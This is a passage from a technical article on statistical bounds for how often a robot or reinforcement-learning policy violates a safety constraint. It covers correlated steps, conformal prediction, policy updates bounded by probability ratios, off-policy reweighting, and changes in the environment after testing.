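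$$\sqrt{9\,t_{\text{mix}}\cdot\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The two-state chain with $\lambda=0.99$ has a mixing time of at most 138 steps, which gives a margin of 0.43 for 10,000 steps. The same theorem allows a more careful choice of the constant, which reduces the margin to 0.30. Both margins are well above the 0.17 from the spectral gap, so a tester who knows $\lambda$ should use the spectral gap bound.

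A better proof could improve the constant but not remove the bound's dependence on the mixing time. In *Chernoff-Hoeffding Bounds for Markov Chains*, Chung, Lam and colleagues (2012) consider a chain that switches between two states about once every $T$ steps. The chance that it spends $t$ steps entirely in one state is about $e^{-t/T}$, so any bound based on the mixing time has to allow for such runs.

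Many simulated robots have no finite mixing time. Reinforcement learning theory often assumes that the effect of a system's starting state fades under every policy, but *Hoeffding's Inequality for Markov Chains under Generalized Concentrability Condition* (Chen, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) notes that deterministic simulators with a deterministic policy violate this assumption. Two such robots that start a millimetre apart may converge towards the same motion without ever being in exactly the same state. The paper proves Hoeffding-type bounds under weaker kinds of convergence that cover some of these systems, provided that the averaged quantity changes smoothly with the state.

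A yes-or-no violation jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of the unsafe region instead of changing smoothly. A tester could replace it with a score that rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the robot approaches that edge. The average score is never below the violation rate, so an upper limit on the average score is also an upper limit on the rate. However, near misses then count as partial violations.

### Rare violations

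Hoeffding's inequality is loose for rare events, and allowing for correlation does not change that. For a run without any violations there is a much better limit, which needs nothing beyond $\lambda$. If the chain starts in its long-run distribution, then

$$\Pr(\text{no violation in } n \text{ steps})\le(1-p)\big(1-p(1-\lambda)\big)^{n-1}.$$

For the two-state chain with positive $\lambda$ this is an equality, but the inequality holds for every chain with the same $\lambda$. To see why, take two functions $g$ and $h$ that are zero in every violating state and have mean square 1. Their means $a$ and $b$ satisfy $a^2\le1-p$ and $b^2\le1-p$, because the functions differ from zero on only a share $1-p$ of the long-run distribution. The definition of $\lambda$ then gives

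$$\mathbb E[g(S_t)h(S_{t+1})]\le ab+\lambda\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}\le1-p(1-\lambda).$$

Each further safe step therefore multiplies the bound by at most $1-p(1-\lambda)$.

Setting the bound on the probability of a clean run equal to $\delta$ and solving for $p$ gives the upper limit on $p$. For 10,000 clean steps at $\lambda=0.99$, the limit is 0.030, close to the Clopper–Pearson limit for $n(1-\lambda)=100$ independent steps. The Markov-chain version of Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.17.

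If there are violations, the tester can use a Bernstein-type inequality, which takes the small variance of rare events into account. Paulin proves one for reversible chains, which look statistically the same when run backwards. For yes-or-no outcomes it implies

$$\Pr(p-\hat p\ge\varepsilon)\le\exp\Big(-\frac{n(1-\lambda)\,\varepsilon^2}{4p(1-p)+10\varepsilon}\Big).$$

Its constants are large, so it helps only in long runs. The table shows upper limits for runs without violations, at $\lambda=0.99$ and $\delta=0.05$.

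| Method | 10,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hoeffding, treating steps as independent (invalid) | 0.012 | 0.0012 |
| Hoeffding for Markov chains | 0.17 | 0.017 |
| Bernstein for Markov chains | 0.37 | 0.0042 |
| Clean-run formula | 0.030 | 0.0003 |

The Bernstein limit falls below Hoeffding's at about 57,000 steps. If a million steps include 10,000 violations, it is 0.016 and Hoeffding's is 0.027.

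Most controlled systems are not reversible; for example, a film of a car braking looks wrong when played backwards. For these chains, Paulin replaces the spectral gap with a pseudo spectral gap, which also accounts for transitions over several steps, and the constants roughly double. The pseudo gap is 0.5 for the pairs of coin tosses, whose ordinary absolute gap is zero. Huang and Li use another gap, which is positive for every finite chain that can reach any state from any other. Their bound can be weaker than the classical Bernstein form when violations are rare and the margin is small compared with the standard deviation of the violations.

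### Starting outside the long-run distribution

The spectral-gap results assume that the test's starting state is drawn from the long-run distribution, but in a real test the engineers usually choose where the robot starts. There are two ways to account for this difference.

One way to handle a test that doesn't start from the long-run distribution is to allow for a larger failure probability. Suppose the starting distribution makes no state more than $C$ times as likely as it is in the long run. The bound is then at most $C$ times as likely to fail as in a stationary test, so the tester replaces $\ln(1/\delta)$ with $\ln(C/\delta)$. If the robot always starts in a state that it occupies 0.1% of the time, $C=1{,}000$ and the margin grows from 0.17 to 0.31. With continuous positions and speeds, a fixed starting state has a long-run probability of zero, so no finite $C$ exists and this method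 gives no bound.

The tester can instead discard the beginning of the run. By Paulin's bound, the probability of any event after $t_0$ steps differs from its long-run value by at most $2^{-\lfloor t_0/t_{\text{mix}}\rfloor}$. Discarding ten mixing times, or 1,380 steps in the two-state example, reduces this difference below 0.001. The tester subtracts the difference from $\delta$ and applies the Markov-chain inequality to the remaining 8,620 steps. The margin is 0.19, only slightly wider than it would be with the full run. If the mixing time were longer than a tenth of the run, no steps would remain.

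### Blocking

All of these bounds require the full state to be Markov, which a tester with only a log of violations or a video of the robot cannot easily check. Blocking instead works for any stationary process, meaning one whose statistics do not change over time, as long as parts of it that are far apart in time are nearly independent.

The β-mixing coefficient $\beta(a)$ measures how far the parts of a process before and after a gap of $a$ steps are from being independent. Suppose we take a record of the process, delete $a$ successive steps, and replace everything after the gap with the corresponding part of an independent run. Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, define $\beta(a)$ as the largest change this replacement can make to the probability of any event, wherever the gap falls. The process is β-mixing if $\beta(a)$ shrinks to zero as the gap grows.

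The tester cuts the run into $k$ blocks with gaps of $a$ steps between them, ignores the gaps, and computes the fraction of violating steps in each block. Imagine replacing the blocks one after another with independent copies. This takes $k-1$ replacements, each of which changes the probability of a misleading result by at most $\beta(a)$. For blocks of equal length, Hoeffding's inequality then gives

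$$\Pr(p-\hat p\ge\varepsilon)\le e^{-2k\varepsilon^2}+(k-1)\,\beta(a).$$

The last term comes from the remaining dependence. It uses up part of $\delta$, and increasing the margin cannot offset it. Its exact size depends on how the proof arranges the blocks. For example, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) accounts for the remaining dependence with a term $4(k-1)\beta(a)$ and adds another term for the dependence between training and calibration data.

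For the two-state chain, $\beta(a)$ is at most $\frac12\lambda^{a+1}$. Suppose $\lambda=0.99$ and the tester keeps every 625th of 10,000 steps. This leaves 16 blocks of one step each, and dependence between the blocks takes up $15\times0.00094=0.014$ of the total $\delta=0.05$. With the remaining 0.036, the Hoeffding margin is 0.32. If all 16 steps are safe, the exact binomial limit is 0.19. Smaller gaps would give more blocks but also more dependence between them.

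Discarding 9,984 steps seems wasteful. For Markov chains, Chung and colleagues use every step by dividing the run into interleaved sequences and averaging the exponential terms in the proof. A union bound over the sequences would instead multiply the failure probability by the number of sequences.

A tester can also use longer blocks, such as 100 steps, and count a block as a violation if any of its steps violates the constraint. The blocks then act as episodes, and the binomial formula bounds the chance that a 100-step stretch of operation contains a violation.

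The weak point of these bounds is their reliance on the mixing coefficient $\beta(a)$. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026) warn in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series* that mixing conditions can be hard to verify and may fail even for simple models with short memory.

### Martingales

The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality requires neither independence nor a mixing time, and its margin uses all $n$ steps. Let $r_t$ be the probability that step $t$ violates the constraint, given everything before it. The difference $r_t-X_t$ has mean zero given the past, so the running total of these differences is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value, given the past, equals its current value.

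Hoeffding's lemma also holds conditionally on the past. Paulin uses this version in his own proof. Applied to the last step, it gives

$$\mathbb E\big[e^{s(r_n-X_n)}\,\big|\,\text{past}\big]\le e^{s^2/8}.$$

The same argument then works for the step before, and so on back to the first. The product of these factors is $e^{ns^2/8}$, exactly as for independent samples. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

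$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n r_t\le\hat p+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 10,000 steps the margin is 0.012, regardless of the correlation. But the left side is the average risk along the path that occurred, not the long-run rate $p$.

In the two-state chain with $p=0.05$ and $\lambda=0.999$, the average conditional risk along a run can be far below the long-run violation rate. A run of 10,000 steps has a 58% chance of containing no violations. After each safe step in such a run, the risk at the next step is only $p(1-\lambda)=0.00005$. The average conditional risk along the run is about 0.00006, well below the limit of 0.012. The long-run rate is nearly a thousand times higher, and if the next run begins in a violating state, the risk of another violation at the following step is 0.999.

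The inequality bounds the risk the system ran during this test. That can help an auditor review a completed trial, especially if the policy changed along the way. Predicting future operation requires a further assumption that connects future risks to the ones on the observed path.

### Where λ comes from

The bounds on the long-run rate require the chain's spectral gap or mixing time, which the tester rarely knows. For a finite, reversible chain, *Mixing time estimation in reversible Markov chains from a single sample path* (Hsu, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2017) shows how to calculate confidence intervals for both from one trajectory, without knowing anything else about the chain.

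Their method counts how often each state follows each other state and uses the counts to estimate the transition probabilities. It then computes the gap from the estimated transition matrix and works out how far errors in the matrix could have shifted the gap. The usual error formulas contain the unknown gap, so a tester would need to know the gap already to calculate the uncertainty in an estimate of it. This method avoids that problem because the accuracy of the estimated probabilities for a state depends on how often the chain visited that state, not on how fast the chain mixes.

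To be safe, the tester has to use the upper end of the interval for $\lambda$. If the interval runs from 0.98 to 0.995, for example, using 0.995 raises the margin for 10,000 steps from 0.17 at $\lambda=0.99$ to 0.24. The interval can also miss the true $\lambda$, so the tester has to set aside part of $\delta$ for that error. Setting aside half raises the margin to 0.27.

Later methods do not require the Markov chain to be reversible. *Estimating the Mixing Time of Ergodic Markov Chains* (2019) removes this requirement by using Paulin's pseudo spectral gap. *Empirical and Instance-Dependent Estimation of Markov Chain and Mixing Time* (2019) uses a different measure of dependence and obtains much narrower intervals. The usual definition of mixing time depends on the worst starting state, so *Optimistic Estimation of Convergence in Markov Chains with the Average-Mixing Time* (2024) uses an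 average-case counterpart.

For a trained policy, the main obstacle is the number of states. Hsu and colleagues need on the order of $1/(\pi_\star(1-\lambda))$ steps, up to logarithmic factors, where $\pi_\star$ is the long-run share of the rarest state. Six sensor readings with ten levels each give a million states, so $\pi_\star$ is at most one in a million. At $\lambda=0.99$, that requires at least 100 million steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, which would take 116 days at ten steps a second.

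Merging states into a few broad categories would reduce the number of states, but the merged process need not be Markov. Merging can also hide slow changes, such as brake wear. The correlation between successive violations can be small even when $\lambda$ for the full state is close to 1.

No estimator can determine how long violations last from a record that contains none. Suppose two robots each have a 0.0003 chance of entering a violating state after a safe step. One always recovers at the next step, while the other takes 1,000 steps on average, so their long-run violation rates are 0.03% and 23%. If both start safe, each has a 5% chance of completing 10,000 steps without a violation. If both do, their records will be identical, and an estimator will have no basis for giving them different violation rates.

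Hsu and colleagues formalize this idea with two chains that differ only in how they leave a rare state. If a chain spends a fraction of about $\bar\pi$ of its time in the rare state over the long run, a trajectory of at most $1/(4\bar\pi)$ steps will probably never reach it. For any estimator that uses a trajectory this short, there is a chain for which the estimated gap is off by at least 1/8 with probability at least 3/8.

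The same applies to any mode of operation that the test never reached, such as a frozen road or a failed sensor. An estimate of $\lambda$ from the data describes only how quickly the system moves among the conditions it visited. The value of $\lambda$ used in a safety claim therefore has to rest partly on engineering knowledge.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction reverses the calculation by letting the tester choose how often a limit may be exceeded and then finding the limit. For example, each step might get a score that rises as a robot gets closer to an obstacle. From the scores of $n$ calibration steps, split conformal prediction picks a threshold that about 95% of them do not exceed. It then predicts, with probability at least 95%, that the next score will not exceed the threshold either.

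This guarantee requires exchangeable data, meaning that reordering the observations would not change their joint distribution. Successive steps of a robot are not exchangeable. Yet conformal prediction often works well on time series, and Barber and Pananjady explain why. For a stationary process and a threshold with nominal coverage $1-\alpha$, the probability that the next score stays within the threshold is at least

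$$1-\alpha-\min_\tau\Big\{\frac{\tau}{n+1}+2\beta(\tau)\Big\}.$$

The gap $\tau$ appears only in the proof, so the tester does not have to delete any data. If the score also depends on the previous $L$ steps, the loss grows by about $L/n$.

For example, suppose the score stays the same with probability 0.99 at each step and is otherwise a fresh draw from a fixed distribution. Then $\beta(\tau)$ is at most $0.99^{\tau+1}$. With 10,000 calibration steps, the best choice is $\tau=527$ and the loss of coverage is at most 0.063, so if the nominal coverage is 95%, the actual coverage is at least 88.7%.

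Barber and Pananjady also simulated prediction errors that each combined the current random shock with the previous $t$ shocks. Over a million trials per setting, the average loss of coverage was roughly proportional to $t/n$. Earlier theory had guaranteed only that the loss was at most of order $\sqrt{t/n}$. They also proved that some stationary processes lose at least a constant fraction of what the new bound allows, so the new bound cannot be improved much in general.

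The loss is smaller than the Markov-chain margins partly because the guarantee is weaker. It is a single probability over both the calibration data and the next step, with no separate confidence level $\delta$, so it averages over good and bad calibration sets. If calibration falls in a quiet period, the threshold may be far too low, and later scores will then exceed it much more often than 5% of the time.

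An operator will eventually compare the promised coverage with the fraction of steps actually covered. Zhai and colleagues study how much this fraction varies by chance when steps are dependent, which helps distinguish a faulty method from an unlucky period. When the dependence is very strong, the fraction's distribution may not approach a normal distribution even over long records, so the usual error bars can be wrong.

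Other conformal methods adjust the threshold after every step, raising it when the score exceeds it and lowering it slightly otherwise. They can keep the long-run share of exceedances near a target without assuming that the process is stationary. But moving the threshold doesn't make the policy safer. If a robot starts driving closer to people, the method raises the threshold until the exceedance rate returns to the 5% target, while the robot keeps driving just as close. A tester with a fixed safety requirement still needs a bound on how often the policy violates it.

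The table compares what each method requires and what it bounds.

| Method | What the tester must know or assume | Quantity bounded | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding for Markov chains | Markov state, stationary start, upper bound on $\lambda$ below 1 | Long-run share of violating steps | Margin grows by $\sqrt{(1+\lambda)/(1-\lambda)}$ |
| Clean-run formula | Same, and no violations in the test | Long-run share of violating steps | About $n(1-\lambda)$ steps count instead of $n$ |
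| Mixing-time bound | Markov state, upper bound on $t_{\text{mix}}$ | Expected share in a run with the same start | Margin grows by up to $3\sqrt{t_{\text{mix}}}$ |
| Bernstein for Markov chains | Markov state, stationary start, bound on a spectral gap | Long-run share of violating steps | Large constants, so it needs long runs |
| Blocking | Stationary process, upper bound on $\beta(a)$ | Long-run share of violating steps | Few blocks, and $(k-1)\beta(a)$ comes out of $\delta$ |
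| Azuma–Hoeffding | Nothing about dependence | Average conditional risk along the observed path | No limit on the long-run rate or the next run |
| Split conformal prediction | Stationary process, upper bound on $\beta(\tau)$ | Chance that the next score exceeds the threshold, averaged over calibration data | Coverage falls by up to $\tau/(n+1)+2\beta(\tau)$, with no separate $\delta$ |

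## When the deployed policy is not the tested one

Each limit on the violation probability given so far applies to one fixed policy. If developers change the policy after the test, the test episodes no longer come from the distribution of trajectories that the deployed policy produces, so the limit applies only to the old policy.

Updating a policy changes the agent's actions and therefore which states it reaches. Suppose a warehouse robot passes a pillar on the left in 1,000 test episodes without a violation. After further training it passes on the right, where a forklift works. The new policy may act almost the same as the old one in every state the test visited, but the test provides no information about the right-hand side. Small changes also add up over an episode. If the new policy departs from the old one in 1% of steps, independently at each step, 63% of 100-step episodes will contain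 at least one departure.

A policy can change without any further training. Many algorithms train a policy that picks its actions at random, with learned probabilities, and developers then deploy a greedy version that always takes the most probable action. Suppose episodes last ten steps and a robot hits a shelf if it moves forward at every step. A policy that moves forward with probability 0.6 at each step hits the shelf in $0.6^{10} \approx 0.6\%$ of episodes, while its greedy version hits it every time. In other cases the greedy version is safer, because it avoids rare erratic actions. Developers who plan to deploy the greedy version should test it.

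Some systems keep learning after deployment, so the policy may change after every episode, and a record of 1,000 episodes can come from 1,000 different policies. The martingale argument for correlated steps still bounds the average of their violation probabilities, but not the latest policy's probability. Developers can freeze the policy and test it again, or limit how far it may move from a policy they have already tested.

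### The policy ratio

SPoRt, the method of Cloete and colleagues, limits how far the policy may move. Let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ be the tested policy and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ the changed one, with violation probabilities $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$. Suppose that the new policy never gives an action more than $\alpha$ times its old probability:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)\le\alpha\,\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)\qquad\text{for all } s \text{ and } a.$$

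If the environment stays the same, the starting and transition probabilities in the product formula for a trajectory cancel when we divide its new probability by the old one:

$$\frac{\Pr_{\text{new}}(\tau)}{\Pr_{\text{old}}(\tau)}=\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}\le\alpha^T.$$

No trajectory becomes more than $\alpha^T$ times as likely. Adding up the probabilities of all the trajectories that violate the constraint gives

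$$p_{\text{new}}\le\alpha^T p_{\text{old}}.$$

Cloete and colleagues prove this for continuous states by following the probability forward one step at a time.

The same result follows without the algebra. Under the ratio limit, the old policy acts as if, at each step, it followed the new policy with probability $1/\alpha$ and some other rule otherwise. It therefore follows the new policy for a whole episode of $T$ steps with probability $\alpha^{-T}$, so its probability of violating the constraint is at least $\alpha^{-T}$ times the new policy's.

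If the old test gave an upper limit $U$ at some confidence level, $\alpha^TU$ is an upper limit for the new policy at the same level. This limit holds simultaneously for every policy whose ratio to the tested policy stays within $\alpha$, so developers can choose among these policies in any way without splitting $\delta$. They can also use the limit throughout training, as long as they compare each version with the original tested policy. If they compared each version only with the previous one, ten updates with a ratio of 1.12 each could compound to a ratio of 3.1.

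The weakness is the exponent. This table shows the largest $\alpha$ that keeps the increase in the limit within a given factor.

| Steps per episode | Limit at most doubles | Limit grows at most tenfold |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 1.072 | 1.259 |
| 21 | 1.034 | 1.116 |
| 100 | 1.007 | 1.023 |
| 1,000 | 1.0007 | 1.0023 |

For a robot with continuous actions, even a ratio limit of 1.12 allows little change to the policy. SPoRt's policies draw each action from a normal distribution. If the mean moves, the new distribution must be narrower than the old one, or the ratio grows without bound in one of the tails. With a single action variable and $\alpha=1.12$, the mean can move by at most 0.11 of the old standard deviation. A greedy version puts all its probability on one point, so its ratio is infinite and SPoRt cannot certify it.

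SPoRt enforces the limit on the ratio while the robot is running. At each step, it replaces the new policy's proposed action distribution with the closest one that respects the limit, which takes milliseconds. The limit therefore holds even in states that the robot never visited in testing.

### The reach-avoid experiment

Cloete and colleagues tried this in Safety Gymnasium, a collection of tasks for safe reinforcement learning. Their robot had to reach a goal without entering a hazard, and running out of time also counted as a violation.

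To keep $T$ small, they made the robot choose actions a tenth as often and cut the time limit from 100 steps to 21, after noticing that the trained robot needed only about 14 on average. A shorter time limit makes more slow episodes count as violations, but it lowers $\alpha^T$. Their procedure recalculates the old policy's bound for each possible time limit from the same episodes and picks the time limit that permits the largest $\alpha$. Using a union bound to account for this choice among up to 100 bounds would raise the confidence parameter from $10^{-7}$ to at most $10^{-5}$, which is still tiny.

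The old policy's limit of 0.009 corresponds to about 45 violations in 10,000 episodes. To get a faster robot, the researchers then trained one policy to drive to the goal while ignoring the hazard, and applied the ratio limit after training. They trained another with the ratio limit applied throughout. They then ran each policy for 1,000 new episodes at several values of $\alpha$.

| $\alpha$ | $\alpha^{21}$ | Limit before any new test | Limit from 1,000 new episodes |
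|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.009 | about 0.025 |
| 1.05 | 2.8 | 0.025 | about 0.025 |
| 1.12 | 10.8 | 0.10 | about 0.025 |
| 1.25 | 108 | 0.98 | about 0.025 |
| 100 | $10^{42}$ | none | about 0.025 if trained under the limit, much higher otherwise |

Both limits in the first row describe the old policy, and the second is higher only because it uses 1,000 episodes instead of 10,000. If the researchers kept the confidence parameter $\delta$ at $10^{-7}$, a limit of 0.025 means three or four violations in 1,000 episodes, about the same rate as before. At $\delta=0.05$, four violations would give a limit of 0.009. Up to $\alpha=1.25$, then, there is no sign that the new policies were less safe, although the advance limit rose a hundredfold.

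The advance limit is so loose because $\alpha$ measures how much the policy changed, regardless of whether the change made a violation more likely. At $\alpha=100$, the formula does not distinguish between the policy trained without regard for the hazard, which drove through it on its average path, and the one trained under the limit, which drove around the hazard.

Cloete and colleagues add that the inequality lets every action become $\alpha$ times as likely at once, which is impossible because the probabilities must sum to 1, and that the resulting overestimate compounds at each step. They conclude that the bound is exact only when $\alpha=1$, but the shelf example is an exception. Its greedy version has $\alpha=1/0.6$, and multiplying the old violation probability of $0.6^{10}$ by $\alpha^{10}$ gives 1, the true probability of a violation. Justifying a smaller factor would therefore require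 some knowledge of which actions are dangerous.

The gain in speed was small. At $\alpha=1.12$, the average successful episode shortened from 14.0 steps to 13.7, in exchange for an advance limit of 0.10. At $\alpha=100$, where the formula gives no guarantee, the policy trained under the ratio limit needed about 12.0 steps.

Retesting gives the better limit once $\alpha$ exceeds 1.05, and it takes only 1,000 short episodes. But retesting means running the new policy, and a violation may injure a person or wreck a machine. The advance limit is available before the new policy runs. At $\alpha=1.12$, it guarantees that a 1,000-episode retest will cause no more than about 97 violations on average. Developers can use the advance limit to decide whether a retest is acceptable and, if they run one, rely on the retest's limit afterwards.

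### Reweighting the old episodes

SPoRt's formula uses only the largest possible ratio. Importance sampling uses the actual ratios in each old episode to estimate how often the new policy would violate the constraint. Each episode gets the weight

$$w_j=\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

which is the probability of its trajectory under the new policy divided by that under the old one. The estimate is the average of $w_jX_j$, where $X_j$ is again 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is exactly $p_{\text{new}}$, provided that the old policy had some chance of taking every action the new one might take.

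A weight can be as large as $\alpha^T$, so the scores $w_jX_j$ lie between 0 and $\alpha^T$ instead of between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's margin grows by the same factor:

$$p_{\text{new}}\le\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n w_jX_j+\alpha^T\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For SPoRt's 10,000 episodes, with $\delta=10^{-7}$ and $\alpha=1.12$, the margin is $10.8\times0.028=0.31$. Importance sampling uses more information, but this margin is three times SPoRt's advance limit of 0.10 because SPoRt starts from an exact binomial limit, which suits rare violations. If SPoRt started from a Hoeffding limit for the old policy, its advance limit would be 0.36.

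The empirical Bernstein inequality gives a tighter limit here too. If the weighted violation rate were 0.0045, like the old policy's, the limit would be at most 0.06.

Rejection sampling, another standard technique, would do better still in this case. Developers keep each old episode with probability $w_j/\alpha^T$. The kept episodes have exactly the same distribution as the new policy's episodes, so the ordinary binomial limit applies. At $\alpha=1.12$, about 930 of the 10,000 would remain. With four violations among them, the limit would be 0.028, close to the limit from 1,000 fresh episodes. At $\alpha=1.25$ only about 90 would remain, and at $\alpha=2$ almost certainly none.

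Importance sampling runs into the same difficulty when the policies differ a lot. In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) tried to guarantee a new policy's performance using episodes that another policy produced. They used a simplified version of mountain car, a task in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. Each episode lasted 20 steps and had a performance score between 0 and 1. After importance weighting, the largest possible score was more than a billion, but the largest in 100,000 episodes was about 316 and the average was 0.191.

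From these data, Hoeffding's inequality gave a 95% lower bound of $-5{,}831{,}000$ on a quantity that cannot be negative. The empirical Bernstein inequality gave $-129{,}703$. Thomas and colleagues obtained 0.154 by capping every weighted score at about 100 before applying a Bernstein-type inequality. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one. They used a twentieth of the data to choose the cap and the rest to calculate the bound.

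Capping the weights lowers the estimated violation probability, which is unsafe because the tester needs an upper bound. The tester can instead bound the probability of a *safe* episode from below and subtract the result from 1. But almost all episodes then contribute to the estimate, and the variation in their weights adds noise. A gap of 0.037 between estimate and bound, as in the mountain car data, would be far too wide to certify a violation probability of 0.01.

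### Estimates with less variance

Other estimators reduce the effect of extreme weights, usually by introducing some bias. *Bootstrapping with Models* (Hanna, Stone and Niekum, 2016) compares several of them.

The per-decision estimator weights each reward or cost only by the ratios up to the step at which it occurs, and it remains unbiased. If the cost is 1 at the first violation and 0 at every other step, a first violation at step 5 gets a weight of at most $\alpha^5$ instead of $\alpha^T$. This helps most when violations happen early.

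Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes, which keeps the estimate between 0 and 1 but biases it towards the old policy. With one episode, the weight cancels and the estimate reflects only the old policy. As data accumulate, the estimate moves towards the new policy's value. If an update has made the policy more dangerous, a small data set therefore tends to give too low an estimate.

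Developers can instead learn a model of the environment from the old episodes and run the new policy in the model. This needs no weights, so the variance can be much lower. But if the model has the wrong form, collecting more data does not remove the error. In one of Hanna and colleagues' tasks, where an agent steered around cliffs, a model with the wrong equations led to a bound that stayed too cautious. They warn that a wrong model can also make a policy look better than it is.

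Doubly robust estimators combine the two approaches by using the weights to correct errors in the model's predictions, so even a poor model does not bias the result in the long run. In a mountain car experiment in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015), this approach led to larger improvements than plain importance sampling, which could not be used to approve policies that differed much from the old one. A bad model can still add variance. In the cliff task, the doubly robust method with the wrong model did worse than weighted per-decision sampling until data was plentiful.

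*CoinDICE* (2020) corrects for how often each policy visits each state and action instead of multiplying ratios along the trajectory. In its experiments, it produced tighter intervals than earlier methods. *PERRY* (2025) proposed two ways to calculate confidence intervals from a mixture of real and synthetic data.

### Approximate intervals

Developers who find the exact margins too wide often use Student's $t$-test or the bootstrap instead. The bootstrap resamples the old episodes with replacement thousands of times, recalculates the estimate each time, and uses the spread of these estimates as the confidence interval. Neither method guarantees an error rate of at most $\delta$ for a finite sample, and Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues (2020) call both "semi-safe" in *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations*.

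Thomas and colleagues measured how often 95% lower bounds were wrong on skewed data that resembled weighted returns, with 100,000 trials for each sample size from 20 to 2,000. Their exact bound was never wrong. The $t$-test was wrong less than 5% of the time in small samples and approached 5% in large ones, while a refined version of the bootstrap stayed near 5% at all sample sizes. Hanna and colleagues also found error rates of about 5% or less for their bootstrap methods, except with only two episodes.

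These results are reassuring for a lower bound on reward, but less so for an upper limit on violations. If a sample misses the few very large weights, its average is too low. This makes a lower bound on reward more cautious, but may put an upper limit on violations below the true value. If the old data contain no violations, both methods and the normal approximation give an upper limit of zero. Hanna and colleagues recommend exact inequalities where safety must be strictly guaranteed and there is enough data.

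None of the weighted methods works well when the new policy is greedy, because an old episode gets a weight of zero if it contains any action that the greedy policy would not take. In the shelf example, about six of 1,000 old episodes would have a positive weight, and each would count 165 times. With continuous actions, no episode would have a positive weight. Hanna and colleagues recommend a learned model for this case. The weights also can't be computed if the old policy's action probabilities are unknown, for instance when the data record doctors' treatment choices.

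### Repeated updates

Some systems repeatedly collect data, update the policy and check it on the data before deployment. Cohen, Yu and Wright (2018), in *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement*, point out that policies similar to the one that collected the data are more likely to pass, because only their estimates have low variance. A safer or better policy that behaves differently may fail simply because the margin of error on its estimate is too wide. The paper proposes deploying several different policies that have passed the check, so that the next round's data support a wider range of candidates.

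Their guarantee has confidence $1-\delta$ per round, so a guarantee for the whole series would require splitting $\delta$ among the rounds. They also use a $t$-test, which makes even the guarantee for one round approximate.

*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) uses no old episodes. It starts from a list of every state in which some action could lead directly to an unsafe state, together with the safe actions there. It then calculates a range for each network parameter so that the greedy action is safe in every listed state whenever all the parameters are within their ranges. Developers can train the policy further for another task as long as they clip the parameters back into these ranges after each update.

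The list includes states that the old policy never visited, so the guarantee still holds when an update changes which states the agent reaches. The guarantee for the original task has no $\delta$ and does not weaken as episodes get longer, whereas SPoRt's limit eventually exceeds 1. However, somebody has to label all the dangerous state–action pairs, which Anisimov and colleagues did for small grid worlds, such as a frozen lake with holes in the ice. A robot that sees through a camera has far too many possible states for such a list. Their method for calculating the ranges also becomes less precise in deeper networks, which leaves less room for further training.

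## When the deployed environment is not the tested one

An unchanged policy can become more dangerous after testing if its environment changes. A warehouse robot that starts braking two metres before an obstacle may stop in time on dry concrete but not on a wet floor. In the product formula for a trajectory's probability, the policy's factors stay the same, while the transition probabilities change from $P$ to some $P'$.

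The $\alpha^T$ limit for changed policies depends on the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. The same argument would work for changed transitions, but it gives no limit if the new environment can produce an event that never occurs in the old one, such as a skid. Total variation can measure the change even when such events are possible.

### The total-variation bound

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event. Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, write it as

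$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(\mu,\nu)=\sup_A|\mu(A)-\nu(A)|.$$

If a robot skids in 0.2% of braking steps during the test and 0.3% in use, and nothing else changes, the distance between the test and deployment distributions for a braking step is 0.001.

Suppose the tested and deployed transition probabilities differ by at most $\eta$ in total variation for every state and action, and episodes start from the same distribution. Then

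$$p_{\text{deployed}}\le p_{\text{tested}}+1-(1-\eta)^T\le p_{\text{tested}}+T\eta .$$

To see why, imagine running the two environments side by side from the same starting state. Two distributions at a distance of at most $\eta$ share at least $1-\eta$ of their probability, so we can link the random draws to make both runs move to the same next state with probability at least $1-\eta$. While the runs agree, the policy sees the same state in both and takes the same action, so they agree for the whole episode with probability at least $(1-\eta)^T$. For only the deployed run to violate the constraint, the runs must have separated, which happens with probability at most $1-(1-\eta)^T$.

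Bian and Abate prove this bound for whole trajectories and apply it to any property that depends on a limited number of steps. The table shows how much the bound adds to the violation probability.

| $\eta$ | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.095 |
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.095 | 0.632 |
| 0.01 | 0.096 | 0.634 | 1.000 |

With $\eta=0.001$ and $T=100$, a tester who sees 1,000 episodes without a violation has to raise the Clopper–Pearson limit from 0.003 to 0.098. A million such episodes would lower the raised limit only to 0.095, because more data from the tested environment contain no information about the deployed one.

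A better proof would not help either, as an example from *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows. An agent stays in a good state forever in one environment, but in the other it has a small chance at each step of falling into a bad state. If that chance is 0.001 and the bad state is a violation, the probability of a violation over 100 steps is 0 in the first environment and 0.095 in the second.

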